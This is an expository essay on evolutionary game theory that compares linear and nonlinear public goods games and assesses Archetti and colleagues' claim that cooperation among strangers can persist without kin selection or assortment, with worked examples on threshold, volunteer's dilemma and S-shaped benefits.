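# Nonlinear public goods as an alternative to kin selection in explaining cooperation

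## Free-riding, assortment and the linear public goods game

In evolutionary biology, cooperation is behaviour that benefits other organisms, and much of it uses up the helper's energy, puts it in danger or leaves it with fewer offspring. Natural selection spreads traits whose carriers out-reproduce their rivals, so such help needs an explanation. Since the 1960s the usual explanation has been kin selection, in which helpers tend to help relatives, who often carry the same genes. Archetti and Scheuring (2011), in *Game theory of public goods in one-shot social dilemmas without assortment*, dispute how much of the cooperation in nature needs that explanation. They argue that strangers can sustain cooperation when the benefit they produce does not rise in a straight line with the number of contributors. The model they object to is the linear public goods game.

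A public good is a benefit that every member of a group receives, whether or not that member helped to produce it. In a standard biological example, some yeast cells secrete invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose into glucose and fructose, and neighbouring cells can feed on these sugars even if they make no enzyme themselves. Similarly, a person who evades taxes still drives on roads that other people paid for. Economists use a stricter definition, under which one user's consumption must also leave the good undiminished for others. The yeast sugars don't meet this definition, because a molecule that one cell absorbs is gone for the others, but Archetti and Scheuring treat such cases as public goods for the purpose of the theory.

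Cooperators give up some of their own payoff to contribute to the public good, while defectors, or free-riders, share the benefit without contributing.

### The linear game

The game has n players. Each cooperator pays a cost c into a common pot, the pot grows by a factor r greater than 1, and all n players split the result equally. With i cooperators in the group,

- a defector gets rci/n;
- a cooperator gets rci/n − c.

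Experimenters run much the same game with people. In the version that *Evolution of Conformity in Social Dilemmas* describes, each player receives an endowment and chooses how much of it to put into the pot. The game is linear because each contribution adds the same amount, rc/n, to every player's share, whether it is the first or the last.

Consider a player with j cooperators among its n − 1 partners. If it defects, it gets rcj/n. If it cooperates, the group has j + 1 cooperators and it gets rc(j + 1)/n − c. Subtract the payoff from defecting from the payoff from cooperating, and j drops out:

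rc/n − c.

A cooperator that contributes c gets back rc/n, and its partners share the rest of the benefit. When r is less than n, contributing causes the same net loss whatever the partners do, so a player who cares only about its own payoff should always defect.

If n = 10, r = 3 and c = 1, each contribution is worth 3 to the group and 0.3 to each member.

| Cooperators among the other nine | Payoff from defecting | Payoff from cooperating |
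|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.7 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 2.7 | 2.0 |

Each player earns 2 if all ten cooperate and nothing if all ten defect, so everyone is better off when everyone contributes. But if one player in a fully cooperating group stops contributing, that player's payoff rises from 2 to 2.7, while the other nine players' payoffs fall to 1.7. *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* shows that, in general, a player gains c(1 − r/n) by defecting, although full cooperation gives each player c(r − 1). Garrett Hardin's "tragedy of the commons" (1968) has the same structure. Each herder keeps the whole profit from an extra cow but bears only part of the damage to the shared pasture, so the herders keep adding cows and ruin it.

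Whether a cooperator does worse, and by how much, depends on the comparison. Within a single group, a cooperator earns 1 less than a defector, because both receive the same share but only the cooperator has contributed. A player that switches from defecting to cooperating loses only 0.7, because its contribution raises its own share by 0.3. If r were 12 instead of 3, the player would gain 0.2 by switching, but cooperators would still earn 1 less than defectors in the same group. Some of the later disagreement about the word "altruism" arises because biologists have different comparisons in mind.

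### Random groups and replicator dynamics

The payoffs describe one group at one moment. To work out how selection acts over many generations, theorists also need assumptions about how groups form and how payoffs affect the number of offspring.

The simplest assumption about groups is a well-mixed population, in which groups form at random, so that cooperators and defectors have the same chance of meeting cooperators. If a fraction x of a very large population cooperates, each partner is a cooperator with probability x, and the probability that exactly j of the n − 1 partners cooperate is

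(n − 1 choose j) · xʲ · (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ʲ.

This is the binomial formula, which also gives the chance of j heads in n − 1 tosses of a biased coin. With a fifth of the population cooperating and groups of ten, an individual has on average 1.8 cooperators among its nine partners. About 13 per cent of individuals have none and about 2 per cent have five or more. Random groups can therefore differ considerably, but cooperators and defectors have the same chance of getting any given number of cooperating partners.

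For reproduction, theorists commonly use the replicator dynamics, the rule that a strategy's frequency grows in proportion to how far its average payoff exceeds the population's average. With two strategies the rule becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[W(C) − W(D)],

where W(C) and W(D) are the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors. The factor x(1 − x) makes change slow when either type is rare, and the bracket sets its direction.

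In the linear game the bracket equals rc/n − c, because both types have the same partners on average and what they receive from them cancels. In the example, W(C) − W(D) is −0.7 at every value of x. Cooperators therefore decline from any starting frequency, even 99 per cent, and the ratio of cooperators to defectors roughly halves with each unit of time. The population's average payoff, 2x, also falls towards zero.

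If r exceeds n, the sign flips and cooperators take over from any starting point, but then there is no dilemma, because each contributor gets back more from its own contribution than it put in. *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (2026) finds that a well-mixed population jumps from full defection to full cooperation at exactly r = n, with no intermediate outcome.

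### How assortment rescues cooperation

Many public goods in nature presumably give the producer less fitness than it loses by making them, yet organisms make them anyway. The standard explanation is assortment, meaning that cooperators meet each other more often than they would by chance, through kinship, limited movement or choice of partner.

Fletcher and Doebeli (2009), in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, show how assortment can favour cooperation by splitting each payoff into a part from the individual's own act and a part from its partners' acts. With n = 10, r = 3 and c = 1, a cooperator gets −0.7 from its own act and a defector gets 0. Each cooperating partner adds 0.3 to either type's payoff. Under random grouping, both types receive the same amount from partners on average, so cooperators earn 0.7 less than defectors. Cooperation spreads if cooperators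 have, on average, over 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, more cooperating partners out of nine than defectors do. For any n and r, this difference must exceed n/r − 1.

In the extreme case where cooperators meet only cooperators and defectors only defectors, cooperation spreads for any r above 1, however large the group. If instead every group contains exactly one cooperator, cooperation loses even when r is greater than n, because every defector has a cooperating partner and no cooperator does. Fletcher and Doebeli conclude that the behavior of an individual's partners matters more for explaining altruism than the individual's return from its own contribution.

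Assortment can be measured as the probability that a cooperator's partner cooperates minus the probability that a defector's partner does. *Assortment and the evolution of cooperation in a Moran process* (Cooney, Allen and Veller, 2015) uses this measure for the linear game. In the example, a cooperator must have, on average, over 2.33 more cooperators among its nine partners than a defector has, so assortment must exceed about 0.26. The paper also describes a population in which assortment stays constant as the frequency of cooperators changes. With a fixed probability, all of an individual's partners are of its own type, and otherwise they are drawn at random from the population.

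If that probability is one half and cooperators make up a tenth of the population, a cooperator has 4.95 cooperating partners on average and earns 0.785, while a defector has 0.45 and earns 0.135. The cooperator's advantage of 0.65 is the same at every frequency, so cooperators can spread from rarity until no defectors remain. Fixed assortment thus reverses the outcome of the linear game but does not produce a lasting mixture of the two types.

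### Relatedness and Hamilton's rule

Relatedness measures how much more likely a partner is than a random member of the population to carry the actor's gene for the trait. If individuals score 1 for carrying the gene for cooperating and 0 for lacking it, relatedness is the regression coefficient, or slope of the best-fitting line, when partners' scores are plotted against actors' scores. With only these two scores, the slope equals the difference in probabilities that Cooney and colleagues call assortment. It is zero in random groups. *The evolution of altruism and the serial rediscovery* (Kay, Keller and Lehmann, 2020) gives a relatedness of 1/2 between siblings and 1/4 between aunt and nephew for species with two copies of each gene and random mating.

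Hamilton's rule, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1963 and 1964, holds that a social trait spreads if relatedness times the benefit to others exceeds the net cost to the actor. Biologists usually write it as rb − c > 0, where r is relatedness, not the multiplier of the pot, and c is the actor's net loss after receiving its own share. In the ten-player example, the net loss is 0.7 and the total benefit to the nine others is 2.7. If group members were as closely related as siblings, rb would be 0.5 × 2.7 = 1.35, which exceeds 0.7, so cooperation would spread. If they were as closely related as aunt and nephew, rb would be 0.675, and cooperation would narrowly fail to spread.

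In *Group selection, kin selection, altruism and cooperation*, van Veelen (2009) proves that Hamilton's rule gives the direction of selection in any linear public goods game, whatever causes the assortment. Applying the rule outside a model is harder. Its costs and benefits are effects on lifetime survival and reproduction, and Kay and colleagues warn that these almost never match a game's payoffs, except in a well-mixed population whose members interact once. Relatives who live near one another also compete for food and space, which can cancel the advantage of helping them.

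Kin selection is selection on a trait through its effects on relatives, who tend to carry the same genes. Hamilton came to regard family ties as one source of relatedness among several. Frank (2013) traces this change in *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory*. Hamilton measured relatedness as a genetic correlation in his papers of the 1960s, replaced this with a regression in 1970, and by 1975 wrote that kinship is "just one way of getting positive regression". Positive regression could also arise if cooperators recognised one another or happened to settle in the same places. Many biologists now use "kin selection" for all of these cases, so a claim that cooperation requires kin selection may mean only that it requires assortment.

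### Group selection, altruism and mutual benefit

Group selection is selection that arises because groups differ in composition and in how many offspring they contribute. In the example, a group with eight cooperators earns 16 in total and a group with two earns 4, although cooperators earn less than defectors in both groups. On this account, cooperation spreads when the advantage of cooperative groups over other groups outweighs the disadvantage cooperators have within their own group.

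The remaining terms classify behaviour by its effects. In *Social semantics*, West, Griffin and Gardner (2007) follow Hamilton in classifying an act by whether it raises or lowers the fitness of the actor and of the recipient. Altruism lowers the actor's lifetime fitness and raises that of others, while mutual benefit raises the lifetime fitness of both. Because these definitions use lifetime fitness, an animal that shares food today and gets more back next month has not behaved altruistically. If the payoffs of the ten-player game stand for lifetime offspring, contributing in a random group is altruism when r = 3, since it lowers the actor's payoff by 0.7 and raises the others' total payoff by 2.7. When r = 12, it is mutual benefit. Some group selection theorists would call it altruism in both cases, because the cooperator still does worse than the defectors in its group.

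The proof that defection wins relied on j cancelling in the subtraction, which happened only because each contribution adds the same rc/n. If the fifth contribution were worth more than the first or the tenth, the net return on cooperating would depend on how many partners already cooperate, and could be positive in some groups. Cooney and colleagues confine their result to the linear game because, with nonlinear benefits, a single number no longer captures how the grouping of individuals affects selection. Archetti and Scheuring knew of no linear public good outside behavioural experiments. The effect of a secreted enzyme, for instance, generally levels off as its concentration rises. The need for assortment may therefore come from the assumption of linear benefits rather than from cooperation itself.

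## How a threshold or S-shaped benefit lets cooperators persist

The simplest nonlinear public good has a threshold. Each of the n members of a group gets a benefit b if at least k of them cooperate, and nothing if fewer do. Each cooperator bears a cost c, smaller than b, whether or not the group reaches the threshold. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas* (Pacheco, Santos and colleagues, 2008) uses an example that Taylor and Ward described in 1982. Three people are in a boat that needs two rowers to get anywhere, and a third rower adds no further benefit.

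### When a contribution pays

In a threshold game, the net return on contributing depends on how many partners cooperate:

- If fewer than k − 1 partners cooperate, the group falls short even with one more contributor, who loses c.
- If exactly k − 1 partners cooperate, one more contribution brings the group up to the threshold, and the contributor gains b − c.
- If k or more partners cooperate, everyone gets b anyway, and one more contributor loses c.

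A contribution therefore pays only if the contributor is pivotal, meaning that exactly k − 1 of the other n − 1 members cooperate. In a well-mixed population, the binomial formula gives the probability of this, and the difference between the average payoffs becomes

W(C) − W(D) = b · (n − 1 choose k − 1) · xᵏ⁻¹ · (1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ − c.

Here xᵏ⁻¹ is the chance that k − 1 particular partners all cooperate, and (1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ is the chance that the remaining n − k partners all defect. The binomial coefficient counts the ways of choosing which partners cooperate. The product of these three terms is the probability of being pivotal, and multiplying it by b gives the average benefit a cooperator gets from its own contribution. Cooperators gain on defectors when this benefit exceeds c, that is, when the probability of being pivotal exceeds c/b.

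For any threshold k above 1 and below n, a contributor is almost never pivotal when cooperators are very rare or very common. De Jaegher (2020), in *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games*, shows that the probability of being pivotal rises to a single peak at a cooperator frequency of x = (k − 1)/(n − 1) and then falls. If the peak is higher than c/b, selection favours cooperators only between the two frequencies at which this probability equals c/b.

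At the upper crossing, cooperators and defectors coexist stably. If cooperators become more common than this, more groups reach the threshold without another contributor, so contributing is less beneficial and cooperators decline. If they become rarer, a contribution more often decides whether a group reaches the threshold, so cooperators increase. The lower crossing is an invasion barrier. If cooperators fall slightly below it, more groups are too far short of the threshold for one contribution to help, so cooperators keep declining until none remain.

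### Three players, two contributors needed

Suppose that the boat's crew have a cost-benefit ratio c/b of 0.32. With payoffs in units of b, a player gets the following:

| Cooperators among the two partners | Payoff from defecting | Payoff from cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.32 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.68 |

Cooperating is the better choice only in the middle row. One of two partners cooperates with probability 2x(1 − x), so the average payoffs are equal when 2x(1 − x) = c/b. The solutions are

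x = 1/2 ± (1/2)√(1 − 2c/b).

When c/b = 0.32, the square root is 0.6 and the equilibria are 0.2 and 0.8. The average payoffs on either side of each equilibrium determine which one is stable.

| Frequency of cooperators | Chance of being pivotal | Average payoff of defectors | Average payoff of cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.01 | −0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
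| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

*The evolution of n-player cooperation* (Bach, Helvik and Christiansen, 2006) analyses a three-player game in which a population that starts with fewer than 20 per cent cooperators loses them all. A population that starts above 20 per cent moves to 80 per cent and stays there, unless it has no defectors at all. The paper describes the equilibrium at 20 per cent as a barrier to introducing cooperation into a population of defectors, and how cooperators might get past it is a separate problem.

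At the stable point, x = 0.8, cooperators do as well as defectors on average, even though they earn 0.32 less than the defectors in any group that contains both types. A cooperator needs one cooperating partner to get the benefit and has at least one 96 per cent of the time. A defector needs two, which it has 64 per cent of the time. The difference of 32 percentage points is worth 0.32b, which equals the cost of contributing. It arises because a cooperator adds itself to the number of contributors in its group, although its partners are no more likely to cooperate than a defector's.

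Hauert and McAvoy (2024), in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, describe this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds within every group can reverse or vanish when averaged over all groups. Some groups contain only cooperators and others only defectors, and these uniform groups make up for what cooperators lose to defectors in the mixed ones.

The stable state is not the best one for the population. The average payoff over both types, in units of b, is the probability that a group has at least two cooperators minus the average cost:

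3x² − 2x³ − 0.32x.

The average payoff is 0.64 at the stable point, peaks at about 0.689 when x is near 0.94, and drops slightly to 0.68 when everyone cooperates. The stable population has too few cooperators to maximize the average payoff because a pivotal contributor provides b to each of three members but receives only one b itself. Adding cooperators raises the average until the chance of being pivotal falls to a third of c/b, or about 0.107.

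Average payoff is highest when some players defect, because a third contribution to a group is wasted. If groups could be chosen deliberately, each would have two cooperators and one defector, for a total payoff of 2.36b, compared with 2.04b for three cooperators. Because groups form at random, the optimal frequency of cooperators, about 0.94, balances wasted contributions against groups with too few cooperators to succeed. Archetti and Scheuring find that an intermediate frequency of cooperators also gives the highest average payoff in a ten-player game with a steep S-shaped benefit. When the cost is low, the stable frequency is close to this optimum.

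As the cost rises, the two equilibria move towards each other. They lie at 0.3 and 0.7 when c/b = 0.42, and at 0.4 and 0.6 when c/b = 0.48. They meet at c/b = 0.5, since a player in this game is never pivotal more than half the time. Above that value only defection is stable. Archetti and Scheuring point out that lowering the cost again doesn't bring the cooperators back. If c/b rises above 0.5 for long enough to eliminate them and then returns to 0.32, the population remains at full defection, because the frequency of cooperators is now below the barrier.

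### One volunteer, everyone, or a number in between

If a single contributor is enough, the game is the volunteer's dilemma, which Diekmann described in 1985. Palfrey and Rosenthal had analysed participation games with a required number of contributors a year earlier. Each member would rather that someone else volunteered, but would volunteer if it knew that nobody else was going to. With k = 1, a contributor is pivotal when all n − 1 partners defect, which has probability (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹. Setting this equal to c/b gives

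x = 1 − (c/b)^(1/(n − 1)).

With three players and c/b = 0.32, about 43 per cent of the population cooperates at equilibrium. Cooperators can spread even when rare, because a lone cooperator in a population of defectors earns b − c, while defectors in groups without a cooperator earn nothing. A cooperator always earns b − c, so defectors must average the same amount, 0.68b, at equilibrium. The population therefore does no better than if everyone cooperated, because the benefit lost in the 18 per cent of groups with no cooperator cancels out the savings in costs.

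At the other extreme, k = n, the good requires every member's contribution. Theorists call this an n-player stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if each keeps to his post. A contributor is pivotal when all its partners cooperate, which has probability xⁿ⁻¹, so cooperators and defectors have equal payoffs at x = (c/b)^(1/(n − 1)). This equilibrium is unstable, so the population moves to full cooperation if x starts above it and to full defection if x starts below it. In the three-player example, it lies at about 0.57. Nobody can free-ride in a fully cooperating group, because a single defection deprives every member of the benefit, including the defector.

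De Jaegher shows that cooperation is hardest to sustain at intermediate thresholds, not at the highest ones. In a group of seven, the highest chance of being pivotal falls from about 0.40 at a threshold of two to 0.33 at three and 0.31 at four, then rises to 0.33 at five and 0.40 at six. With c/b = 0.32, cooperators therefore cannot persist if the group needs four contributors, but can if it needs five, with a stable frequency of about 71 per cent. Intermediate thresholds are hardest because the chance of being pivotal then peaks when about half the population cooperates. The number of cooperating partners varies most between groups at that point, so it is less likely to be exactly k − 1.

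Exact solutions soon become unwieldy as groups grow. For intermediate thresholds, Archetti and Scheuring give an approximation,

x ≈ m ± √[ (2m(1 − m)/(n − 1)) · (1 − c/(bp)) ],

where m = (k − 1)/(n − 1) is the frequency at which contributors are most often pivotal and p is the probability of being pivotal there. They intended it for large groups, but it happens to be exact for the boat. Both m and p are then 1/2, and the formula gives 0.5 ± 0.3.

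These results assume that every cooperator pays the same fixed cost. Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013), in *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*, prove that for intermediate thresholds the pattern is the same when the cost depends on how many others contribute, for example because cooperators divide the work. Low costs give a barrier and a stable mixture, and high costs leave only defectors. The pattern changes if cooperators pay nothing when the group fails, as when a crowdfunding site returns pledges to an unsuccessful project. The economists Höffler and Herold studied such games. Refunds remove the barrier, which comes from the costs that cooperators pay in groups that fail. In the boat, a cooperator whose partners both defect would lose nothing, so cooperators could increase from rarity, and the population would settle at about 81 per cent cooperators.

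### Diminishing, increasing and S-shaped returns

Most public goods don't switch on at one exact number of contributors. For a more general benefit, let B(i) be what each member receives when i members cooperate. A player with j cooperating partners raises the benefit from B(j) to B(j + 1) by contributing, so its net gain is

dⱼ = B(j + 1) − B(j) − c.

The difference W(C) − W(D) is the average of these gains, with each dⱼ weighted by the probability of having j cooperating partners. The gains are all equal in the linear game, but in the boat example they are −0.32, 0.68 and −0.32.

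The order in which contributions gain or lose value can decide the outcome even if the total benefit stays the same. Suppose three players can each give up 0.32 to contribute, and each receives 0.875 if all three do.

| Benefit added by the first, second and third contributor | Net gain with 0, 1 and 2 cooperating partners | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.292, 0.292, 0.292 (linear) | −0.028, −0.028, −0.028 | Only defectors |
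| 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 (diminishing returns) | 0.18, −0.07, −0.195 | Stable coexistence at 0.40 |
| 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 (increasing returns) | −0.195, −0.07, 0.18 | Barrier at 0.60, with full cooperation above it and full defection below |
| 0.125, 0.5, 0.25 (S-shaped) | −0.195, 0.18, −0.07 | Barrier at 0.38 and stable coexistence at 0.82 |

Motro analyzed diminishing and increasing returns in 1991. Under diminishing returns, cooperators and defectors coexist if the first contributor adds more than c and the last adds less. A rare cooperator gains by making the first contribution, and a rare defector gains by withholding the last. Under increasing returns, either everyone cooperates or no one does if the first contributor adds less than c and the last adds more. If every contribution adds less than c, only defectors remain, and if every contribution adds more, everyone cooperates.

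Hauert, Michor and colleagues (2006), in *Synergy and discounting of cooperation in social dilemmas*, put both kinds of return into one formula. The first contributor gives each member a benefit a, and each further contributor gives w times as much as the one before. When w is below 1, returns diminish, as when a colony of cells already has nearly all the food it can use. When w is above 1, they increase, as when a reaction speeds up more than proportionally with the concentration of an enzyme. Averaging over random groups gives an exact condition for equal payoffs, a(1 − x + wx)ⁿ⁻¹ = c, and hence

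x = [1 − (c/a)^(1/(n − 1))] / (1 − w).

The table's row for diminishing returns has a = 0.5 and w = 0.5, and its row for increasing returns has a = 0.125 and w = 2.

Hauert and McAvoy obtain the same two outcomes by modifying the linear game so that the factor r, which multiplies the pot, rises or falls steadily with the number of contributors. In a group of ten, a constant factor below 10 eliminates cooperators. If the factor instead falls from 12 for a lone contributor to 6 when all ten contribute, the population settles at one-sixth cooperators. If it rises from 6 to 12, everyone ends up cooperating only if cooperators start above one-third of the population.

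### Counting equilibria with Bernstein polynomials

In groups of three, finding the equilibria requires solving a quadratic equation. For a general benefit curve in a group of n, W(C) − W(D) is a polynomial in x of degree up to n − 1, and no general algebraic formula gives the roots of polynomials above degree four. For years theorists analysed one benefit function at a time, often with lengthy algebra or numerical methods. Bach and colleagues offered a procedure for analysing any benefit and cost that depend on the number of cooperators. Peña and colleagues then showed that the signs of the gains dⱼ are often enough to characterise the equilibria without solving the polynomial.

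They rely on the fact that a binomially weighted average of fixed numbers is a Bernstein polynomial, a form that the mathematician Sergei Bernstein introduced in 1912 to approximate continuous functions. The fixed numbers, here the gains d₀ to dₙ₋₁, are its coefficients. Two properties matter:

- Near x = 0 the polynomial has the sign of the first non-zero gain, and near x = 1 it has the sign of the last. These signs show whether rare cooperators can increase and whether rare defectors can.
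- The number of equilibria between 0 and 1 equals the number of sign changes in the sequence of gains, or is smaller by an even number.

The limit on the number of equilibria follows from Descartes' rule of signs, which says that a polynomial has at most as many positive roots as its coefficients have sign changes. Dividing W(C) − W(D) by (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹ and writing t for x/(1 − x) gives an ordinary polynomial in t. Each coefficient is one of the gains multiplied by a positive number, so it has the same sign as that gain. Each x between 0 and 1 corresponds to exactly one positive t.

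If the gains never change sign, as in the linear game, there is no mixed equilibrium. If they change sign once, there is exactly one, which is stable if the change is from positive to negative and an unstable barrier if it is from negative to positive. Motro's results follow in a few lines, because gains that steadily fall or rise can change sign at most once.

The gains in the boat example are negative, positive, then negative, so there are at most two equilibria, but there may be none. For example, if c/b were 0.6, the gains would be −0.6, 0.4 and −0.6, which have the same signs, but cooperators would do worse than defectors at every frequency because a player is pivotal at most half the time. So one must also check whether the polynomial is positive at any frequency.

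An S-shaped benefit rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again, so the gains rise and then fall, and they too change sign at most twice. Archetti (2018), in *How to Analyze Models of Nonlinear Public Goods*, lists what can happen:

- If c exceeds the average benefit from one's own contribution at every frequency, only defectors remain.
- If c is below the peak of that average benefit but above what the first and last contributors add, there is a barrier with a stable mixture beyond it.
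- If the last contributor adds more than c but the first adds less, there is a barrier with full cooperation beyond it.
- If the first contributor adds more than c but the last adds less, a stable mixture forms from any starting point.
- If both add more than c, everyone cooperates.

A steep S-shape usually produces both the barrier and the mixture, because the first and last contributors add very little. Pacheco and colleagues studied a benefit that stays at zero below the threshold and then grows in proportion to the number of contributors. In a three-player version with a threshold of two, each member gets 2b/3 from two contributors and b from three. Cooperators and defectors can coexist if c/b is between 1/3 and 4/9. Below 1/3, the third contributor also gains more than c by contributing, so defectors disappear once cooperators pass the barrier. At the common example's ratio of 0.32,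 the population therefore ends up with either all cooperators or all defectors, and the barrier is at a cooperator share of about 0.31.

Pacheco and colleagues also dropped the assumption of an infinite population. In a finite population without mutation, chance eventually eliminates one of the two types, although a mixture near the stable point can last a very long time. If the population is hardly larger than a single group, cooperators are at a disadvantage however common they are. When the whole population forms one group, everybody receives the same benefit but only cooperators contribute to it.

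The sign rule also covers curves that are not S-shaped. In *Evolutionary dynamics in stochastic nonlinear public goods games*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) model groups that have increasing returns with some probability and diminishing returns otherwise. For some parameter values, the average gain from contributing is positive with few cooperating partners, negative with a moderate number and positive again with many. A population that starts with few cooperators then settles at a stable mixture, while one that starts above a critical share of cooperators goes to full cooperation.

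Several theorists contributed to the method. Cuesta and colleagues recognised the Bernstein form in 2007, and Gokhale and Traulsen linked sign changes to the number of equilibria in 2010. Archetti published the classification for S-shaped benefits in 2013 in work on cancer cells. Peña and colleagues set out the general theory around the same time.

### From the linear game to the threshold game

Archetti and Scheuring joined the linear and threshold games in a single family of curves. They use the logistic function, a standard S-shaped curve:

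B(i) = b · [a(i) − a(0)] / [a(n) − a(0)], where a(i) = 1 / (1 + exp[s(h − i)]).

The number h marks the middle of the rise, and s sets its steepness. Subtracting a(0) and dividing by a(n) − a(0) makes the benefit zero when no one contributes and b when everyone does. As s approaches zero, the curve becomes a straight line, which gives the linear game. As s grows, the curve becomes a step, which gives the game with threshold k if h lies between k − 1 and k. Placing h near zero gives diminishing returns, and placing it near n gives increasing returns.

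Archetti and Scheuring find that the steepness of the benefit curve has little effect on where the equilibria lie unless the curve is nearly straight. They conclude that the threshold game is a good approximation to many social dilemmas and that the linear game is a very special case. With three players, h = 1.5 and c/b = 0.42, a perfect step gives a stable cooperator frequency of 0.70, and a curve with s = 5 gives 0.67. But once s falls below about 3.2, where the second contributor adds 68 per cent of the total benefit, the stable mixture disappears and the outcome at this cost is the same as with a linear benefit.

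Whether curvature helps cooperators also depends on the cost. The benefit a player gets from its own contribution, averaged over all cooperator frequencies from 0 to 1, is b/n for any curve, because each possible number of cooperating partners has the same average probability, 1/n. A linear benefit gives b/n at every frequency, while a nonlinear one gives more at some frequencies and less at others. If c is slightly above b/n, a linear benefit eliminates cooperators, but any nonlinear benefit with the same total favours them over some range of frequencies. If c is slightly below b/n, a linear benefit makes everyone cooperate, but a nonlinear one may introduce a barrier or let defectors persist.

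In the boat example with c/b = 0.32, the cost is just below b/n, which here is b/3. If the same total benefit came in three equal steps, cooperators would take over from any starting frequency, so the threshold makes cooperation harder to establish and leaves a fifth of the population defecting. At c/b = 0.42, the linear game eliminates cooperators, but the threshold game can keep them at 70 per cent of the population.

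## The argument of Archetti and colleagues that assortment is not required

Archetti, Scheuring and Yu (2020), in *The Non-Tragedy of the Non-Linear Commons*, use the results for nonlinear benefits to criticise the way biologists explain cooperation in nature. They reason as follows:

- Biologists concluded that cooperation needs assortment, or else rewards and punishments, from games with linear benefits.
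- Public goods in nature are almost never linear.
- With nonlinear benefits, cooperators and defectors can coexist stably in a well-mixed population of unrelated individuals.
- Finding cooperators in nature, or cooperators living alongside defectors, is therefore not in itself evidence of kin selection or spatial clustering.

Archetti and colleagues also reject the idea that producers keep making a public good because they get more of it than their neighbours do. On their view, this private benefit only lowers the cost c. The behaviour still needs explaining if c remains above zero, and otherwise there is no dilemma to explain.

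The preprint has two versions, from April and June 2020. The first abstract opposes the view that public-goods cooperation needs assortment or enforcement "to evolve", and the second adds "and be maintained". The second wording fits the model better, because a stable mixture explains how cooperation lasts once cooperators have passed the invasion barrier, not how they pass it. In the second abstract, Archetti and colleagues also name microbiology, cancer biology and behavioural ecology as the sources of their evidence. Both abstracts call the assumption of linearity "never true in biology", but the main text of the first version calls public goods only "almost always" nonlinear and lists the existence of a linear one among the open questions.

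### Linear games and Foster's alternative

The result for linear games is correct, but both abstracts also state that assortment is needed only when benefits are linear. The boat is a counterexample. Its benefit is a sharp step, yet cooperators die out in random groups whenever c/b exceeds 0.5.

Not all kin selection theorists had assumed linear benefits, either. *Diminishing returns in social evolution* (Foster, 2004) modelled groups whose members divide their resources between helping the group and competing with one another to reproduce. An individual's fitness is its share of the group's reproduction multiplied by the group's performance. If both are proportional to investment, the group performs at a fraction r of the level it would reach without internal competition. Here r is relatedness within the whole group, including the actor's relatedness to itself, so a group of five unrelated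 individuals has r = 1/5 and reaches 20 per cent of the maximum.

Foster then let returns diminish. If members spend a proportion z of their resources on competition and the group's performance is 1 − z⁵, the same five strangers reach 56 per cent of the maximum performance. They contribute only 15 per cent of their resources, down from 20, but the first contributions raise performance so much that the group still does better. With accelerating returns, the group does worse than with linear ones.

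Foster gives the example of vampire bats, which regurgitate blood for roost-mates that failed to feed. A full bat can't use all its blood efficiently, while a little blood keeps a starving one alive. Foster's model predicts almost ideal sharing once relatedness passes about 0.05, and the bats' average relatedness is 0.08 to 0.1. On this account, diminishing returns allow extensive sharing even when relatedness is low. Foster regards diminishing returns as acting in addition to relatedness, whereas Archetti and colleagues emphasise that cooperation can persist with no relatedness between partners.

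### Does biochemistry make public goods nonlinear?

Archetti and Scheuring draw on biochemistry to argue that secreted molecules have nonlinear effects. Besides enzymes whose effect levels off, they cite enzymes with several subunits. When a molecule binds to one subunit, the others bind more readily, which gives an S-shaped response. Chains of signalling enzymes can act almost like switches. Archetti and colleagues add growth factors, whose effects on cells also tend to be S-shaped, and two kinds of social examples: part of a flock is enough to spot a predator, and a vaccination campaign can stop an epidemic without reaching everyone.

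The theory needs a curve that relates the number of producers to fitness, and enzyme kinetics alone doesn't provide one. In the standard textbook model, a reaction speeds up in direct proportion to the amount of enzyme, while adding substrate brings diminishing returns. Adding producers brings diminishing returns for other reasons, such as the substrate running out. Foster mentions two more reasons, that cells can take up food only so fast and that other nutrients may be in short supply.

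Even if the benefit levels off, a group may occupy only a short, nearly straight part of the curve. Suppose the benefit is proportional to E/(K + E), where E is the enzyme concentration and K is the concentration that gives half the maximum effect. Three players share the enzyme, and contributing reduces a player's payoff by 0.42 times the benefit that all three would produce together.

| Enzyme from each cooperator | Share of the total benefit added by the first, second and third | Outcome in random groups |
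|---|---|---|
| K | 67, 22 and 11 per cent | Stable coexistence at 31 per cent cooperators |
| K/30 | 35, 33 and 31 per cent | Only defectors |

The enzyme is the same in both rows, but in the second row no contribution brings a benefit as large as its cost. Similarly, a group gets only increasing returns from a molecule with an S-shaped effect if full cooperation doesn't take the group past the steep part of the curve, and only diminishing returns if a single producer already does. Biochemistry therefore gives good reason to doubt that any public good is exactly linear, but it doesn't establish that the benefit is curved enough, over the range that matters, for cooperators and defectors to coexist.

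Measured benefit curves are better evidence, and Archetti and colleagues plot several, including those for iron-scavenging molecules in bacteria, growth factors in tumour cells and group hunting in wolves. Predicting the outcome also requires the group size and the cost, and they acknowledge that researchers rarely have both. The number of cells that share a molecule is uncertain because it is hard to measure how far the molecule diffuses. In social vertebrates, observers can count the group and often measure its success, but the cost to each participant is difficult to estimate. Archetti and colleagues had to assume a cost for the wolves, and in their model cooperators disappear if it is above about 0.2.

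### "Not necessary" and "not operating"

If either of two processes can keep cooperators in a population, we can't tell from the presence of cooperators which one is operating. This is the most secure part of the argument. But a nonlinear benefit doesn't rule out kin selection, either. Archetti and colleagues write, "We are not claiming that assortment and enforcement are irrelevant."

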